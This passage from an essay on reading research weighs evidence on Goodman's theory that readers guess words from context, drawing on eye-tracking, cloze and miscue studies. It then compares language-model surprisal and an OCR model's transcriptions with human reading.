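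The way Goodman counted also exaggerates the effect, because he looked only at words the children had missed. Suppose a child has a two-thirds chance of reading each of 90 words correctly on each attempt, with or without context. The child misses about 30 in the list, then reads about 20 of those correctly in the story. By Goodman's measure, context helped with two-thirds of the missed words, although it had no effect. The child would also misread about 20 of the 60 words read correctly in the list, but the measure leaves these out. Real children always know some words and never know others, so chance probably explains only part of Goodman's result.

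Later writers sometimes overstated the result. Nicholson, Bailey and McArthur (1991), in *Context cues in reading*, call it a 60% to 80% gain in accuracy. But a child who misses 10 words out of 100 and then recovers 8 of them has corrected 80% of the errors, which raises accuracy from 90% to 98%.

Tom Nicholson, a reading researcher in New Zealand, dealt with the order problem in another 1991 paper, *Do children read words better in context or in lists?* He balanced the order, so that some children read the story first, and he separated good readers from poor ones. The poor readers and the youngest children still read the words better in the story, but the older good readers did not. Nicholson and colleagues repeated the comparison with other children and again concluded that the popular view needed revising.

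Goodman was right that context helps some children read words they would otherwise miss. But it helps the weakest readers most, which is hard to reconcile with his theory that this use of context is the mark of skill.

### Weaker readers depend on context more

In 1975 Keith Stanovich, then a doctoral student in psychology at the University of Michigan, and a fellow student, Richard West, began to test readers of different ages and abilities. They expected skilled readers to rely more on context to recognise words, as Goodman had claimed. But in Stanovich's later account, quoted by Hanford, "It was the poorer readers, not the more skilled readers" who did so.

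In an experiment published in 1978, West and Stanovich had fourth-graders, sixth-graders and college students read the beginning of a sentence, such as "the dog ran after the", and then read the next word aloud as fast as they could. The word fitted the sentence ("cat"), clashed with it, or followed a neutral opening that gave no clue. All three groups were faster with a word that fitted than with one after the neutral opening. A clashing sentence slowed the children but not the college students. The most likely explanation is that the college students had recognised the word before a wrong expectation could interfere. When Stanovich and West later made the print harder to see, clashing sentences slowed college students too.

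In 1980 Stanovich proposed the interactive-compensatory model. "Interactive" means that readers draw on several sources of information at once, which Goodman would have accepted. "Compensatory" means that a reader who is weak in one source relies more on the others. A child who decodes slowly needs context more, and there is time for it to help. A skilled reader has usually identified the word before context can make a difference.

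Bayes' rule, described in the previous section, predicts the same pattern. Suppose the printed word is "house". In a neutral context, "house" and "horse" are equally likely, while a helpful context gives "house" a probability of 0.9. For a reader whose evidence from the print favours "house" by only 4 to 1, the helpful context raises the probability of "house" from 0.80 to 0.97. For a reader whose evidence favours it by 1,000 to 1, the probability rises only from 0.999 to 0.9999. Both readers know the language equally well and combine the evidence in the same way, but context helps the weaker reader more because that reader gets less information from the print.

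Good readers may well be better than poor readers at guessing a missing word when asked, because they usually know more words and more about the world. They are also better at using context to work out what a passage means. The finding is only about how much they need context to recognise a word that is in front of them.

Hempenstall (2006), in *The three-cueing model*, points out that a child who cannot read most of the words on a page has no useful context to work from. The preceding words help with the next one only if the child has read enough of them correctly. Context is therefore a poor substitute for decoding, even though the children who decode badly are the ones who turn to it.

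One objection to these experiments is that people do not normally read by naming single words against the clock. In *Prediction in reading*, a review of some forty years of work, Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024) note that such tasks may bring out strategies that people do not use in ordinary reading for meaning. Researchers who record eye movements can largely avoid this problem, because their participants only have to read.

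### What skilled readers take in from the page

A reader's eyes move along a line of print in jumps, stopping for about a quarter of a second between them. Readers take in print during the stops, which psychologists call fixations, and take in almost nothing during the jumps.

Luke and Christianson (2016), in *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*, recorded the eye movements of 84 students as they read the Provo Corpus, a set of passages from news articles, popular science and fiction. The students' only task was to understand what they read. On the first pass, they skipped 32% of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and 62% of function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "and"). Weighted by how many words of each kind the passages contain, that is a little over 40% of all words.

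A reader can see a word without looking straight at it, so this finding doesn't by itself support Goodman's claim that readers sample the text. To find out how much readers see at each fixation, George McConkie and Keith Rayner developed the moving-window technique in the 1970s. A computer tracks the reader's gaze and shows normal text only in a window around it, replacing the letters outside with x's or other letters. The window moves with the eyes. If the window is too small, reading slows down, which shows that readers were using the missing letters.

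Skilled readers of English need to see about 3 or 4 letters to the left of where they are looking and about 14 or 15 to the right. They can identify letters only up to about 7 or 8 to the right. Beyond that they mostly pick up where the spaces are, which helps them decide where to look next. A reader who skips "the" has therefore usually been close enough to identify all three letters.

In a related method, the experimenter changes a word while the reader's eyes are jumping to it. The reader first sees wrong letters out of the corner of the eye, then sees the right word directly. Readers spend longer on the word than they do when it was correct all along, so they must have begun to use its letters before looking directly at it.

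Goodman might still be right that readers ignore many of the letters within a word. An email that circulated widely in 2003 seemed to show this. It claimed that people can easily read text in which the letters inside each word are jumbled, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. The email was written that way, and most people who received it could read it.

In *Raeding Wrods With Jubmled Lettres* (2006), Rayner and colleagues measured how much jumbled letters slow reading. College students read normal sentences at 255 words a minute. When some words had two neighbouring letters swapped, their speed fell by 11% to 227 if the swapped letters were inside the word (as in "probelm"), by 26% to 189 if they were at the end, and by 36% to 163 if they were at the beginning.

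If the students had been sampling the first letter or two and guessing the rest from context, swapping two letters in the middle would not have slowed them. It slowed them by 11%, so they did use those letters. The slowdown is fairly small for misspelt words, so readers do seem to tolerate some disorder among the middle letters. Swaps at the beginning slowed them more, so those letters matter more, which fits Goodman's observation that children often get the first letter right when they get the rest wrong.

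The eye-movement evidence therefore shows that skilled readers are selective about where they look but much less selective about which letters they use, because most letters in a text fall close enough to some fixation for the reader to use them. Goodman treated these two kinds of selection together.

### How predictable real text is

Guessing can save a reader effort only if the guesses are usually right. To measure how often they would be right, Luke and Christianson collected cloze responses for the Provo Corpus before the eye-tracking study. The passages have 2,689 words in all, and an average of 40 people guessed each word.

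The overall average was 22% correct, but accuracy differed greatly between kinds of word. Luke and Christianson called a word highly predictable if more than 67% of people supplied it.

| Kind of word | Average cloze probability | Share of words that were highly predictable | Share of words that were people's most common answer | Responses with the right part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0.17 | 8% | 26% | 72% |
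| Verbs | 0.16 | 5% | 28% | 72% |
| Adjectives | 0.07 | 2% | 9% | 30% |
| Adverbs | 0.13 | 4% | 19% | 25% |
| Function words | 0.30 | 19% | 40% | 42% |

About 5% of content words were highly predictable. A reader who always guessed the word that people most often expected would have been wrong about seven times in ten.

Earlier researchers found similar results. In *Phonological recoding and self-teaching*, Share (1995) cites Patrick Finn's analysis of more than 5,000 words, which 675 children in grades 4 to 8 guessed correctly 29.5% of the time. Share also reports Philip Gough's figures of 40% for function words and 10% for content words.

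Share adds that the words a child is least likely to recognise are also the hardest to guess. In Finn's data, rare words were less predictable than common ones, with a correlation of 0.55 between a word's frequency and its predictability. A child seldom needs help with "the", but may well need it with "harbour", where context helps much less. Share thinks this is because writers usually leave out what readers could work out for themselves. For example, readers could easily guess the end of "We walked into the restaurant and sat down at a table", so few writers would include the last three words. His conclusion that guessing from context must fail is a little too strong, since some content words in real text are highly predictable. But it holds well enough for his main concern, which is whether children could build up a stock of known words by guessing, since for that they need the exact word,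 not a synonym.

How strongly low cloze scores count against Goodman's theory depends on what he meant by a guess. They do not refute his 1967 version, in which the reader picks up some graphic cues before guessing. But Goodman sometimes reversed this order. In a 1973 passage quoted by Hempenstall, the reader uses grammar and meaning to predict the print, then samples it "to confirm his prediction". A prediction made before seeing the print will usually be wrong, and the reader will have to identify the word from its letters anyway.

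The last column of the table shows that people predict the next word's part of speech much more often than the word itself. When the next word was a noun, 72% of responses were nouns, and the figure for verbs was the same. Even people who chose the wrong verb usually put it in the right tense. Wrong answers also tended to be related in meaning to the right one, as "decrease" is to "reduce". People therefore often know what sort of word is coming without knowing which word it is. Goodman saw something similar in the boy who read "the" for "your", a different word with the same grammatical role.

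### What expectation does for skilled readers

There is strong evidence that expectation affects skilled reading. Wong and colleagues trace the eye-movement research back to two experiments that Susan Ehrlich and Keith Rayner published in 1981. One put the same word in contexts that did or did not make it predictable, while the other kept the context the same and changed the word. In both, readers were more likely to skip the predictable word, and spent less time on it when they did look at it. Many later studies have found the same.

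Luke and Christianson found that the effect extended beyond highly predictable words. A word that 10% of people had guessed had an advantage over one that 1% had guessed, even when most people had expected something else. Knowing a word's likely part of speech or meaning also helped, beyond the benefit of being able to guess the word itself.

They then tested whether wrong guesses slow readers down. The seven words in ten that most people had not expected are natural conflict tests. If readers commit to their best guess, they should slow down when it is wrong, and slow down more when the context pointed strongly to the wrong word. Suppose 60% of people expected "glass" and the text has "jug". A reader who has settled on "glass" has to abandon it, so "jug" should take longer to read than it would in a passage where no word was strongly expected.

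Luke and Christianson found no such delay. For content words, a strong expectation of a different word had no reliable effect on reading time, and it made readers more likely to skip the actual word. For function words, it made reading faster on most measures. Perhaps a context that suggests "glass" also prepares the reader for other containers for milk, including jugs. Readers were slightly more likely to look back at earlier text when a different word was strongly expected, but this was the only sign of difficulty.

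This result counts against Goodman's description of a reader who tentatively chooses a word, then confirms or rejects it. Luke and Christianson argue instead for "graded prediction", in which context makes many words, meanings and grammatical forms somewhat easier to process at once. There is no penalty when one of them fails to appear, because the reader has nothing to withdraw. Their evidence is correlations across real text, and someone could object that skilled readers do make definite guesses but discard them with no measurable effect on their reading. But then it is hard to say what the guesses contribute.

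Faster reading of predictable words also doesn't show whether readers prepare for a word before they see it or find it easier to fit into the sentence afterwards. Luke and Christianson favour preparation, because predictability affects the earliest measures, including whether readers skip the word. Other researchers have looked for evidence of prediction before the expected word appears.

Listeners' eye movements can show signs of prediction. Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide (1999) showed people a picture of a boy, a cake and some other objects. Those who heard "The boy will eat" looked towards the cake sooner than those who heard "The boy will move", before the word "cake" had been spoken. Wong and colleagues caution that the picture had narrowed the options. The cake was the only edible thing in view, so listeners had far fewer possibilities to consider than a reader has.

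The best-known evidence from reading comes from an experiment by Katherine DeLong and colleagues (2005), which relied on English using "a" before consonant sounds and "an" before vowel sounds. Participants read "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly", followed by either "a kite" or "an airplane". The researchers measured the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger for words that are harder to process in context.

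As expected, the N400 was smaller for more predictable nouns. DeLong and colleagues reported a similar pattern at the article before the noun. "An" produced a larger N400 when the context made "kite" the likely noun, although "an" means the same as "a" and the noun had not yet appeared. They concluded that readers had anticipated "kite" in enough detail to know that it begins with a consonant.

Mante Nieuwland and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 participants. They found the effect of predictability on the nouns but no reliable effect on the articles. Wong and colleagues also cite an earlier failure to replicate the article effect. But a 2020 analysis by Thomas Urbach and colleagues, including DeLong, did find it. If the article effect exists, it is small enough that a study ten times the size of the original can fail to detect it.

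The experiment also made prediction unusually easy. The sentences were written to make a particular noun likely, which few sentences in real text do. The words appeared one at a time, two per second, about half the speed at which Rayner's students read normal sentences, so participants had extra time to think ahead. Even a clear result would have shown only that readers can anticipate the form of a word in these conditions, not that they rely on doing so in ordinary reading. The effect on the nouns, which nobody disputes, is what we would expect if prediction is graded.

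### Two defences of the guessing game

Bever accepts that the print constrains readers, but defends Goodman more broadly by arguing that all language understanding, including reading, is reconstruction. His simplest evidence comes from speech. When a speaker says "ap", "at" or "ack" without releasing the final consonant, the mouth makes no sound at the end, yet a listener hears a "p", a "t" or a "k". The information is in the preceding vowel, and the listener's brain uses it to supply the silent consonant.

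For whole sentences, Bever describes a process he and David Townsend proposed in 2001, in which "we understand everything twice". The listener first gets a quick and likely meaning by applying common patterns, such as the English habit of putting the doer before the verb and the thing acted on after it. The listener then uses that meaning to work out the sentence's full grammar, and checks the result against the words.

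Bever supports this with experiments on text spacing. His group wrote programs that slightly widened the spaces between phrases, at points readers could detect from small words such as "was" and "at". He reports that reading speed and comprehension each improved by roughly 15%. When the group put the wider spaces where a linguist would divide the sentence, comprehension was worse than with ordinary text. Bever takes this as a sign that readers begin with rough, readily available cues and work out the exact structure later. His group had patented several of the procedures, so he had an interest in the outcome.

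These findings are about how readers group words into phrases and arrive at a meaning. Readers could do all of that after identifying every word from its letters, so the findings are not direct evidence of how they identify words. The comparison with speech is also limited, because speakers run sounds together and leave some out, and listeners have to reconstruct what is missing. In Bever's example, "panter" and "pander" in American speech differ only in the length of a vowel. On a clearly printed page, by contrast, all the letters are there. Bever may be right about understanding in general while Goodman is wrong about how skilled readers recognise words.

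Ellis and Bloch (2020) offer a more recent defence in *Neuroscience and Literacy*, treating reading as an instance of predictive coding. They also argue that readers don't need to decode letter by letter, because they can recognise familiar words as wholes through a route in the brain that does not involve sounding out. Skilled readers do recognise most words without sounding them out, but this doesn't mean they recognise them without using the letters. If skilled readers relied on a word's general look, swapping two letters in the middle would hardly have slowed Rayner's students.

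Ellis and Bloch make a better point about method when they complain that many brain-imaging studies of reading use single words or nonsense words, and so give only a partial picture of what happens when someone reads a text for a purpose. Goodman had made a similar complaint for decades. When Hanford asked him about the laboratory evidence, he answered, "My science is different." He wrote that he had wanted from the beginning to do research "in the real world", and that the 1965 study was the only time he asked anyone to read a word list.

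The complaint is partly justified for the naming experiments, but much less so for the eye-movement studies, whose participants read connected text for meaning. They read from a screen with their chins on a rest, but there is no obvious reason why this would make them use more letters than usual.

Part of Goodman's reply, however, concerns the purpose of reading rather than the evidence. He told Hanford that "word recognition is a preoccupation" and that the purpose of reading is to make sense. On that view, a child who says "pony" for "horse" has succeeded, and experiments on accuracy measure the wrong thing. People can reasonably disagree about what schools should value. But Goodman also claimed that skilled readers use fewer graphic cues, and experiments can test that claim about how people read, whatever the purpose of reading may be.

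### Why miscues cannot settle the question

Goodman's followers have produced hundreds of miscue studies, and many fit his theory. Jensen, for example, used Goodman's taxonomy to compare strong and weak readers from the second and sixth grades, all reading the same third-grade story aloud. When the strong readers substituted a word, it looked less like the printed word than the weak readers' substitutions did. This seems to match Goodman's prediction that better readers depend less on the print.

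Miscues can mislead because they include only the words a reader got wrong. Imagine a good reader and a poor reader who each read 1,000 words. The good reader makes 10 errors, 8 of them because context overrode the print. The poor reader makes 100 errors, 50 of them for that reason. Context caused 80% of the good reader's errors and only 50% of the poor reader's, but it misled the good reader 8 times in 1,000 words and the poor reader 50 times. The good reader's percentage is high because accurate decoding prevented most of the other errors.

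The same data can also support opposite conclusions about poor readers. In *A comparison of the reading miscues of older struggling readers*, Lang (2018) studied 39 children in New Zealand who all read at the level of a typical eight-year-old. Thirteen were younger children making normal progress, and the rest were older children with reading difficulties. The struggling readers' miscues looked and sounded as much like the printed words as the younger children's did, but fitted the grammar and sense of the sentence less often. Lang concluded that struggling readers could make better use of context, which seems to contradict Stanovich's finding that poor readers use it more.

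Both can be right, because a child may turn to context often and still guess badly if they have misread the earlier words or have too little attention left to keep track of the meaning. Miscues show how well a guess fits the sentence, but not how often the child needed to guess or how they identified the words they read correctly.

Goodman made this worse by choosing stories that were somewhat too hard for each child, to get enough miscues to study. That is a good way to learn what children do when they get stuck, but it gives a poor sample of fluent reading.

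Goodman studied errors because he thought that correct responses hide the process behind them. Timing can reveal that process even when the response is correct. A reader may say "cat" correctly after both a sentence that fits the word and one that clashes with it, but the difference in speed shows how much the context contributed. Fixation times show this for silent reading. Researchers could therefore study the words that people read correctly, which for a skilled reader are nearly all words, and this evidence went against Goodman.

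### Which parts of the claim survive

The experiments count most strongly against Goodman's claim that more skilled readers need fewer graphic cues. Better readers get more from the print and need context less to recognise words, the reverse of what he proposed. Skilled readers don't look directly at every word, so he was right that they sample the page in that sense, but they can't do without most of the letters, as he supposed they could.

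Readers skip predictable words more often than unpredictable ones, so expectation has some influence on which words they look at. But many of the words they skip are short function words, which they can usually identify without looking directly at them or relying on context.

Skilled readers do not seem to choose a word and then check it against the print. Such guesses would be wrong too often, and readers show no sign of being slowed by them. It remains plausible that context prepares readers to some degree for many possible words, which speeds up recognition of the one that appears. Goodman was early in insisting that grammar and meaning affect reading from moment to moment, and most of his critics now agree with him on that.

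Goodman's assumption that errors reveal the normal process does not hold for skilled readers. When readers cannot identify a word from its letters, they do play something like the guessing game, which Goodman described well. Beginners and struggling readers do this with words they cannot decode, and anyone does it when a page is smudged.

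## Language-model probabilities compared with human reading times

Cloze responses are slow to collect, but a language model can compute probabilities for a text of any length, so researchers can now study how expectation affects reading across a whole novel. They compare each word's surprisal, which rises as the word's probability falls, with the time people spent reading it. A close match does not by itself show that people and models read in the same way.

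### How the comparison works

Long words take longer to read than short ones, and rare words take longer than common ones. Rare words also tend to be unexpected, so a simple correlation between surprisal and reading time would mix these influences. Researchers try to separate them with a regression, a formula that estimates how much each property of a word adds to its reading time:

time = *a* + *b*₁ × length + *b*₂ × frequency + *b*₃ × surprisal + error.

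*Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The researcher fits two statistical models of reading time, a baseline without a surprisal term and a full model with one, then tests both on reading times not used in the fitting. For each word, each model gives a bell curve of likely reading times. The model's score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the curve's height at the time the reader actually took. The average difference between the two models' scores measures how much surprisal improves the predictions.

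Suppose a reader spends 290 milliseconds on a word. The baseline predicts 250, the full version predicts 270, and both curves have a standard deviation of 100. The full version's score is higher by (40² − 20²)/(2 × 100²) = 0.06. The full version halves the error, but the gain is small because individual reading times vary so much. Kiegeland and colleagues plot their gains in hundredths. So a model can fit reading times better than every competing model and still explain little of why a particular person spent longer on a word.

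Some of the data come from eye-tracking and some from self-paced reading, in which people press a key to reveal each word. Both use natural text, which is uncontrolled, and a regression may not fully remove the influence of word length and frequency. Brothers and Kuperberg give an example in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*. An analysis of people reading newspapers seemed to show that the frequency of the next word affected the time spent on the current one, but the effect disappeared in controlled experiments.

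### A straight line or a logarithm?

Researchers who use this method consistently find that people take longer to read improbable words. They disagree about exactly how reading time varies with probability, which matters because different accounts of reading predict different relationships.

Suppose a reader guesses one likely word in advance, as Goodman described, and a correct guess saves 50 milliseconds. If the reader guesses each word as often as it occurs in such contexts, a word with a probability of 0.2 saves 10 milliseconds on average, one with a probability of 0.01 saves half a millisecond, and one with a probability of 0.0001 saves almost nothing. Average reading time therefore falls linearly as probability rises. Brothers and Kuperberg point out that a reader who prepares many words at once, each in proportion to its probability, would produce the same linear relation.

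Surprisal theory instead predicts a logarithmic relation. It assumes that a reader has many possible interpretations of a sentence in mind and that each new word rules some of them out. If a word had a probability of 1/8, the surviving interpretations had 1/8 of the total probability before it arrived and have all of it afterwards, so each becomes eight times as probable. The standard measure of this change is the average logarithm of that factor, here log₂ 8, or 3 bits, which equals the word's surprisal. If reading time is proportional to the size of the change, every halving of a word's probability adds the same amount of time, so a fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds as much time as a fall from 1 to 0.01.

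In 2021, Brothers and Kuperberg tested the two predictions with 216 words, writing three sentences for each. For example, "glasses" followed "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", "She looks very different when she has to wear" or "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". On average, 91% of people supplied the target word in the first kind of sentence, 20% in the second and 1% in the third. One group read the sentences at their own pace. Another heard the beginnings, then named a picture of the missing word.

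| | From 91% to 20% | From 20% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability (linear account) | 71 points | 19 points |
| Rise in surprisal (logarithmic account) | 2.2 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Extra reading time, 216 people | 20 ms | 4 ms |
| Extra picture-naming time, 36 people | 173 ms | 47 ms |

The delay was longer for the larger fall in probability, as the linear account predicts. A straight line also fitted the naming times of all 36 people better than a logarithmic curve. Brothers and Kuperberg then pooled eight earlier eye-tracking experiments, and a straight line again fitted better overall.

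Shain, Meister and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (2024). They combined six datasets, with over 2.2 million data points, from people reading newspapers, stories and an Agatha Christie novel. They compared reading times with probabilities from five language models, using a regression that could learn a curve of any shape. Reading times kept rising roughly in step with surprisal even as a word's probability fell below about 2%, where they should level off on the linear account.

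Brothers and Kuperberg used the same word in all three sentences, so its length and frequency cannot explain their result. But they estimated its probability from about 90 responses per sentence, too few to distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, and the two accounts differ most among such improbable words. They also added probabilities from two language models, but these explained nothing further. When Shain and colleagues reanalysed the same reading times with probabilities from GPT-2, however, a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line. They also found a logarithmic relation in the Provo passages using people's cloze responses. The logarithmic relation has better support for ordinary text, though slightly steeper or shallower curves fit almost as well.

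This is evidence against the idea that readers rely on one guess at a time. A reader who did would almost never guess a word with a probability of 0.001 or 0.0001, and so should read both at the same speed. Luke and Christianson's readers also gave no sign of having committed to a guess, since they did not slow down when a strongly expected word failed to appear.

But a logarithmic relation doesn't show that readers are revising their interpretation of a sentence after identifying the word, because identifying the word from its print can produce the same curve. Suppose a reader samples the print until the odds in favour of one word reach 1,000 to 1, and each sample favours the true word by 4 to 1. If the context makes the true word and its rival equally likely, five samples are enough (4⁵ is 1,024). If the context makes the true word 64 times less likely than its rival, the reader needs eight,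 because the first three only cancel out the context. Each fourfold fall in the odds set by the context requires one more sample, which is a logarithmic relation. Brothers and Kuperberg describe an existing theory of this kind, the Bayesian Reader.

### Better predictors can fit people worse

Until about 2022, language models that were better at predicting the next word also gave surprisals that fitted reading times better. With larger models, the trend reversed. Oh and Schuler's 2023 paper, *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit …?*, tested 17 models from three families, with about 124 million to 66 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It compared their surprisals with self-paced reading times for stories and eye-tracking data for newspaper editorials. In every family and on both sets of data, surprisals from the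 smallest model fitted reading times best, and the fit grew steadily worse as the models grew larger.

Their baseline included word length and position but not frequency, so frequency might have affected the comparison. But Shain and colleagues controlled for frequency and still found that the smallest GPT-2 fitted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters.

Oh and Schuler found that the larger models' surprisals were too low for nouns and adjectives, especially names. Oh and Linzen, in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A large model has probably learned that the answer is Tupelo, so it gives that word a low surprisal. Many readers don't know this and slow down. An English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas developers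 trained the Llama 3 models on up to 15 trillion.

Models also retain earlier text much better than people do. A transformer can use a word that appeared thousands of words earlier, such as "onions" in a shopping list, to predict the same word when it appears again. When a passage is repeated, models give its words probabilities close to one. People read the repeated passage faster, but not as fast as they would if they remembered it word for word. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence that memory causes the mismatch as preliminary, because most of it comes from natural texts rather than experiments that vary what readers know or remember.

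Kiegeland and colleagues trained GPT-2 further so that its surprisals would fit human reading times more closely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The fit improved, but the model became worse at predicting the next word. This trade-off is only modest support for the memory explanation, since further training for almost any other purpose might also reduce a model's accuracy at its original task.

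*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) gives a simpler explanation. An n-gram model is essentially a table of how often short sequences of words occur. A bigram model predicts each word from only the previous one. To find the probability of "tea" after "of", it divides the number of times "of tea" occurs in a large collection of text by the number of times "of" occurs. Early in training, language models' predictions resemble these statistics, before the models learn to make fuller use of context.

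Michaelov and Levy compared three families of models, at many points in their training, with eye-tracking data from the Provo passages and the Christie novel. The more closely a model's surprisals resembled those of a bigram table, the better they matched reading times, with a correlation above 0.87 on every measure. If reading times mostly reflect short-range statistics, a model will fit them worse once it has learned to predict from the whole passage.

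The timing of eye movements makes this plausible. A first look at a word usually lasts less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs 110 to 150 milliseconds to prepare the next eye movement. Readers must therefore often decide to move on before they have fully worked the previous word into the meaning of the sentence. Expectations that affect this decision must form quickly, and knowing which words usually occur together may be enough to form them. Michaelov and Levy do not think readers use only this kind of context.

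They correlated surprisal with average reading times without removing the effects of word length and frequency. On most of their measures, a word's overall frequency, which ignores context, matched reading times about as well as the bigram table did. Part of their result may therefore mean only that people read rare words slowly. Still, the result gives little support to Goodman's picture of a reader who guesses from grammar, meaning and knowledge of the subject. Larger models use that kind of information better, but the extra accuracy makes their surprisals fit people's reading times worse.

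### Why larger models match people's guesses better

Larger models' predictions more closely resemble the answers people give when they have to name the next word. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared human responses to 3,085 sentence openings, with at least 100 responses each, to the predictions of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models came from the Pythia family, which was designed for studying the effects of size and training.

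People's five most common completions of "He hated bees and feared encountering a" were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The top five from a 160-million-parameter model included "new" and "pest". In place of those two words, the largest model had "colony" and what was probably the beginning of "wasp". Across all the sentences, agreement with people generally rose with model size, but the best correlation was only about 0.49. When three-quarters of people gave the same word, the largest model typically gave it a probability of about a quarter.

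This doesn't contradict the findings on reading times, because completing a sentence differs from reading one. People completing a sentence can think about its meaning before they choose a word, while readers see a word someone else chose and usually move on within a quarter of a second. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that completing a sentence draws more on meaning and reading draws more on short-range statistics. In their data, larger models relied less on such statistics, with the correlation with a table of five-word sequences falling from 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for the largest.

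The materials probably contributed too. Psychologists had written the openings for experiments, and nearly all were seven to ten words long. They gave a model little chance to use text from much earlier, and few probably depended on obscure facts like Elvis's birthplace. Natural texts contain many words that hardly anyone would guess, and a large model's extra knowledge lowers its surprisal on those words well below what readers experience. A larger model can therefore rank people's likely guesses better while predicting less accurately how long they spend on the words they did not guess.

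A model that becomes better at predicting what people say when asked to guess may become worse at capturing what affects them as they read, which is a further reason to distinguish guessing from reading.

### When readers go back

In Goodman's cycle, when a guess does not fit, readers look back to see where they went wrong. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether surprisal can explain looking back as well as it explains ordinary reading times.

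Timkey and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 368 people reading sentences with three kinds of temporary ambiguity. In one example, "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation", most readers first assume that the suspect sent the file. At "deserves" they discover that someone sent it to the suspect. A control version began "The suspect who was sent the file", which removes the ambiguity but keeps "deserves".

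They calculated surprisal in 409 ways, using models of many sizes and designs, including some with limited memory and some with explicit grammar. For each, they estimated how surprisal related to eye movements in ordinary sentences, then used that relation to predict eye movements in the ambiguous ones. If surprisal explains all the difficulty, the same relation should hold in both kinds of sentence.

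| Effect of the ambiguity | Readers | Closest model-based prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the critical word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in looks back from the critical word | 92% | 8% |
| Extra reading and rereading time after looking back from the critical word | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| The same, after looking back from the next word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

The percentages are relative increases. If readers looked back from "deserves" 10 times in 100 in the control version, a 92% increase would mean about 19 times in the ambiguous version, while the models would predict about 11. Surprisal came close to explaining the delay when readers carried on, but explained very little of why they looked back.

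The failure remains even without assuming that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. Timkey and colleagues compared ambiguous sentences with ordinary ones whose words had equally high surprisal. At surprisals of 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back spent an average of 802 milliseconds reading and rereading in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in ambiguous ones. No formula that converts surprisal alone into reading time can produce both averages. A more powerful model would not help either, since larger models predicted smaller effects of ambiguity.

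This supports Goodman's decision to make checking and repair a separate step, because readers respond differently to a word that is merely unexpected than to one that shows they have misunderstood something. But the mistake here is grammatical. Readers have probably identified "sent" correctly and now have to change its role in the sentence, whereas the boy who corrected "hoped" to "opened" had read the wrong word. Looking back in Timkey's experiment is therefore evidence that readers revise an interpretation, not that they had guessed which words were on the page.

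### What a close match leaves open

In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues argued in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* that people and GPT-2 both predict the next word before it arrives, then register how surprising the actual word is. Their evidence was electrical recordings from the brains of people listening to a podcast. This account sounds much like Goodman's guess and test. But Antonello and Huth's objection applies to such comparisons, because features useful for many language tasks could make a model's activations match the brain without any shared prediction. The brain's response to a surprising word isn't decisive evidence of prediction either, because the listener may find that word harder to recognise or fit into the sentence.

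Reading times have the same ambiguity. They show that people are sensitive to how predictable a word is and that a model's probabilities capture part of this sensitivity, but not that the model and the reader identify words in the same way. A text-only model takes in a surprising token just as it does a predictable one, so it has no delay that corresponds to the reader's. A bigram table, which has no procedure for identifying words, can also match reading times well.

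Timkey and colleagues leave open whether surprisal reflects only the work of recognising a word or also the work of fitting it into the sentence. In false-preview experiments, readers first see wrong letters out of the corner of the eye. Predictability then no longer affects the earliest measures of reading time, though it still affects later ones. This suggests that context helps readers identify words while the print is still blurred, which is the part of Goodman's account that best fits the evidence.

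Shain and colleagues could not test this suggestion, because all their eye-tracking data came from reading with normal previews. They point out that self-paced reading has no preview and still shows strong effects of predictability, and that false previews may teach readers to trust their expectations less. More accurate surprisals would not show which explanation is right, since unexpected words should take longer to read under either one. Researchers have to vary print quality and strength of context separately to measure how much each contributes to identifying a word.

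## Tests that put the text in conflict with what the context predicts

With a vision-language model, a researcher can vary the print and the context separately. Using fewer image tokens blurs the print, while replacing sensible words with absurd ones makes the context unhelpful but leaves the print just as clear. If the model then writes a sensible word where the page has an absurd one, it has made a miscue in Goodman's sense.

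### Absurd words on a printed page

DeepSeek-OCR, an optical character recognition (OCR) model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compresses a picture of a page into a small number of image tokens and then writes out the page's text. DeepSeek reports that 64 to 400 image tokens are enough for a page, with 97% precision when there are fewer than ten text tokens per image token. A language model writes the text, so the precision could come from reading the image, from guessing well from context, or from both.

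Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tried to separate the two with 112 pages of English. They typeset the original text as clean images for the first set. The second set kept the same layout but replaced important nouns, verbs and phrases with absurd words of similar shape, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". The third contained only random strings of letters. They scored each transcription by its precision, roughly the share of it that matched the page.

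One sentence on the altered pages had "other whispers of the Squeaker" in place of issues of the Speaker, and "rebound" in place of "repeated". DeepSeek-OCR wrote "Square" for "Squeaker" and "rebroadcast" for "rebound". Both times it kept the first three letters of the printed word and completed them as something more familiar, much like the child who read "train" as "toy".

| Precision of DeepSeek-OCR | Fewest image tokens | Middle setting | Most image tokens tested |
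|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 88.00% | 95.23% | 97.93% |
| Text with absurd substitutions | 76.75% | 91.56% | 97.31% |
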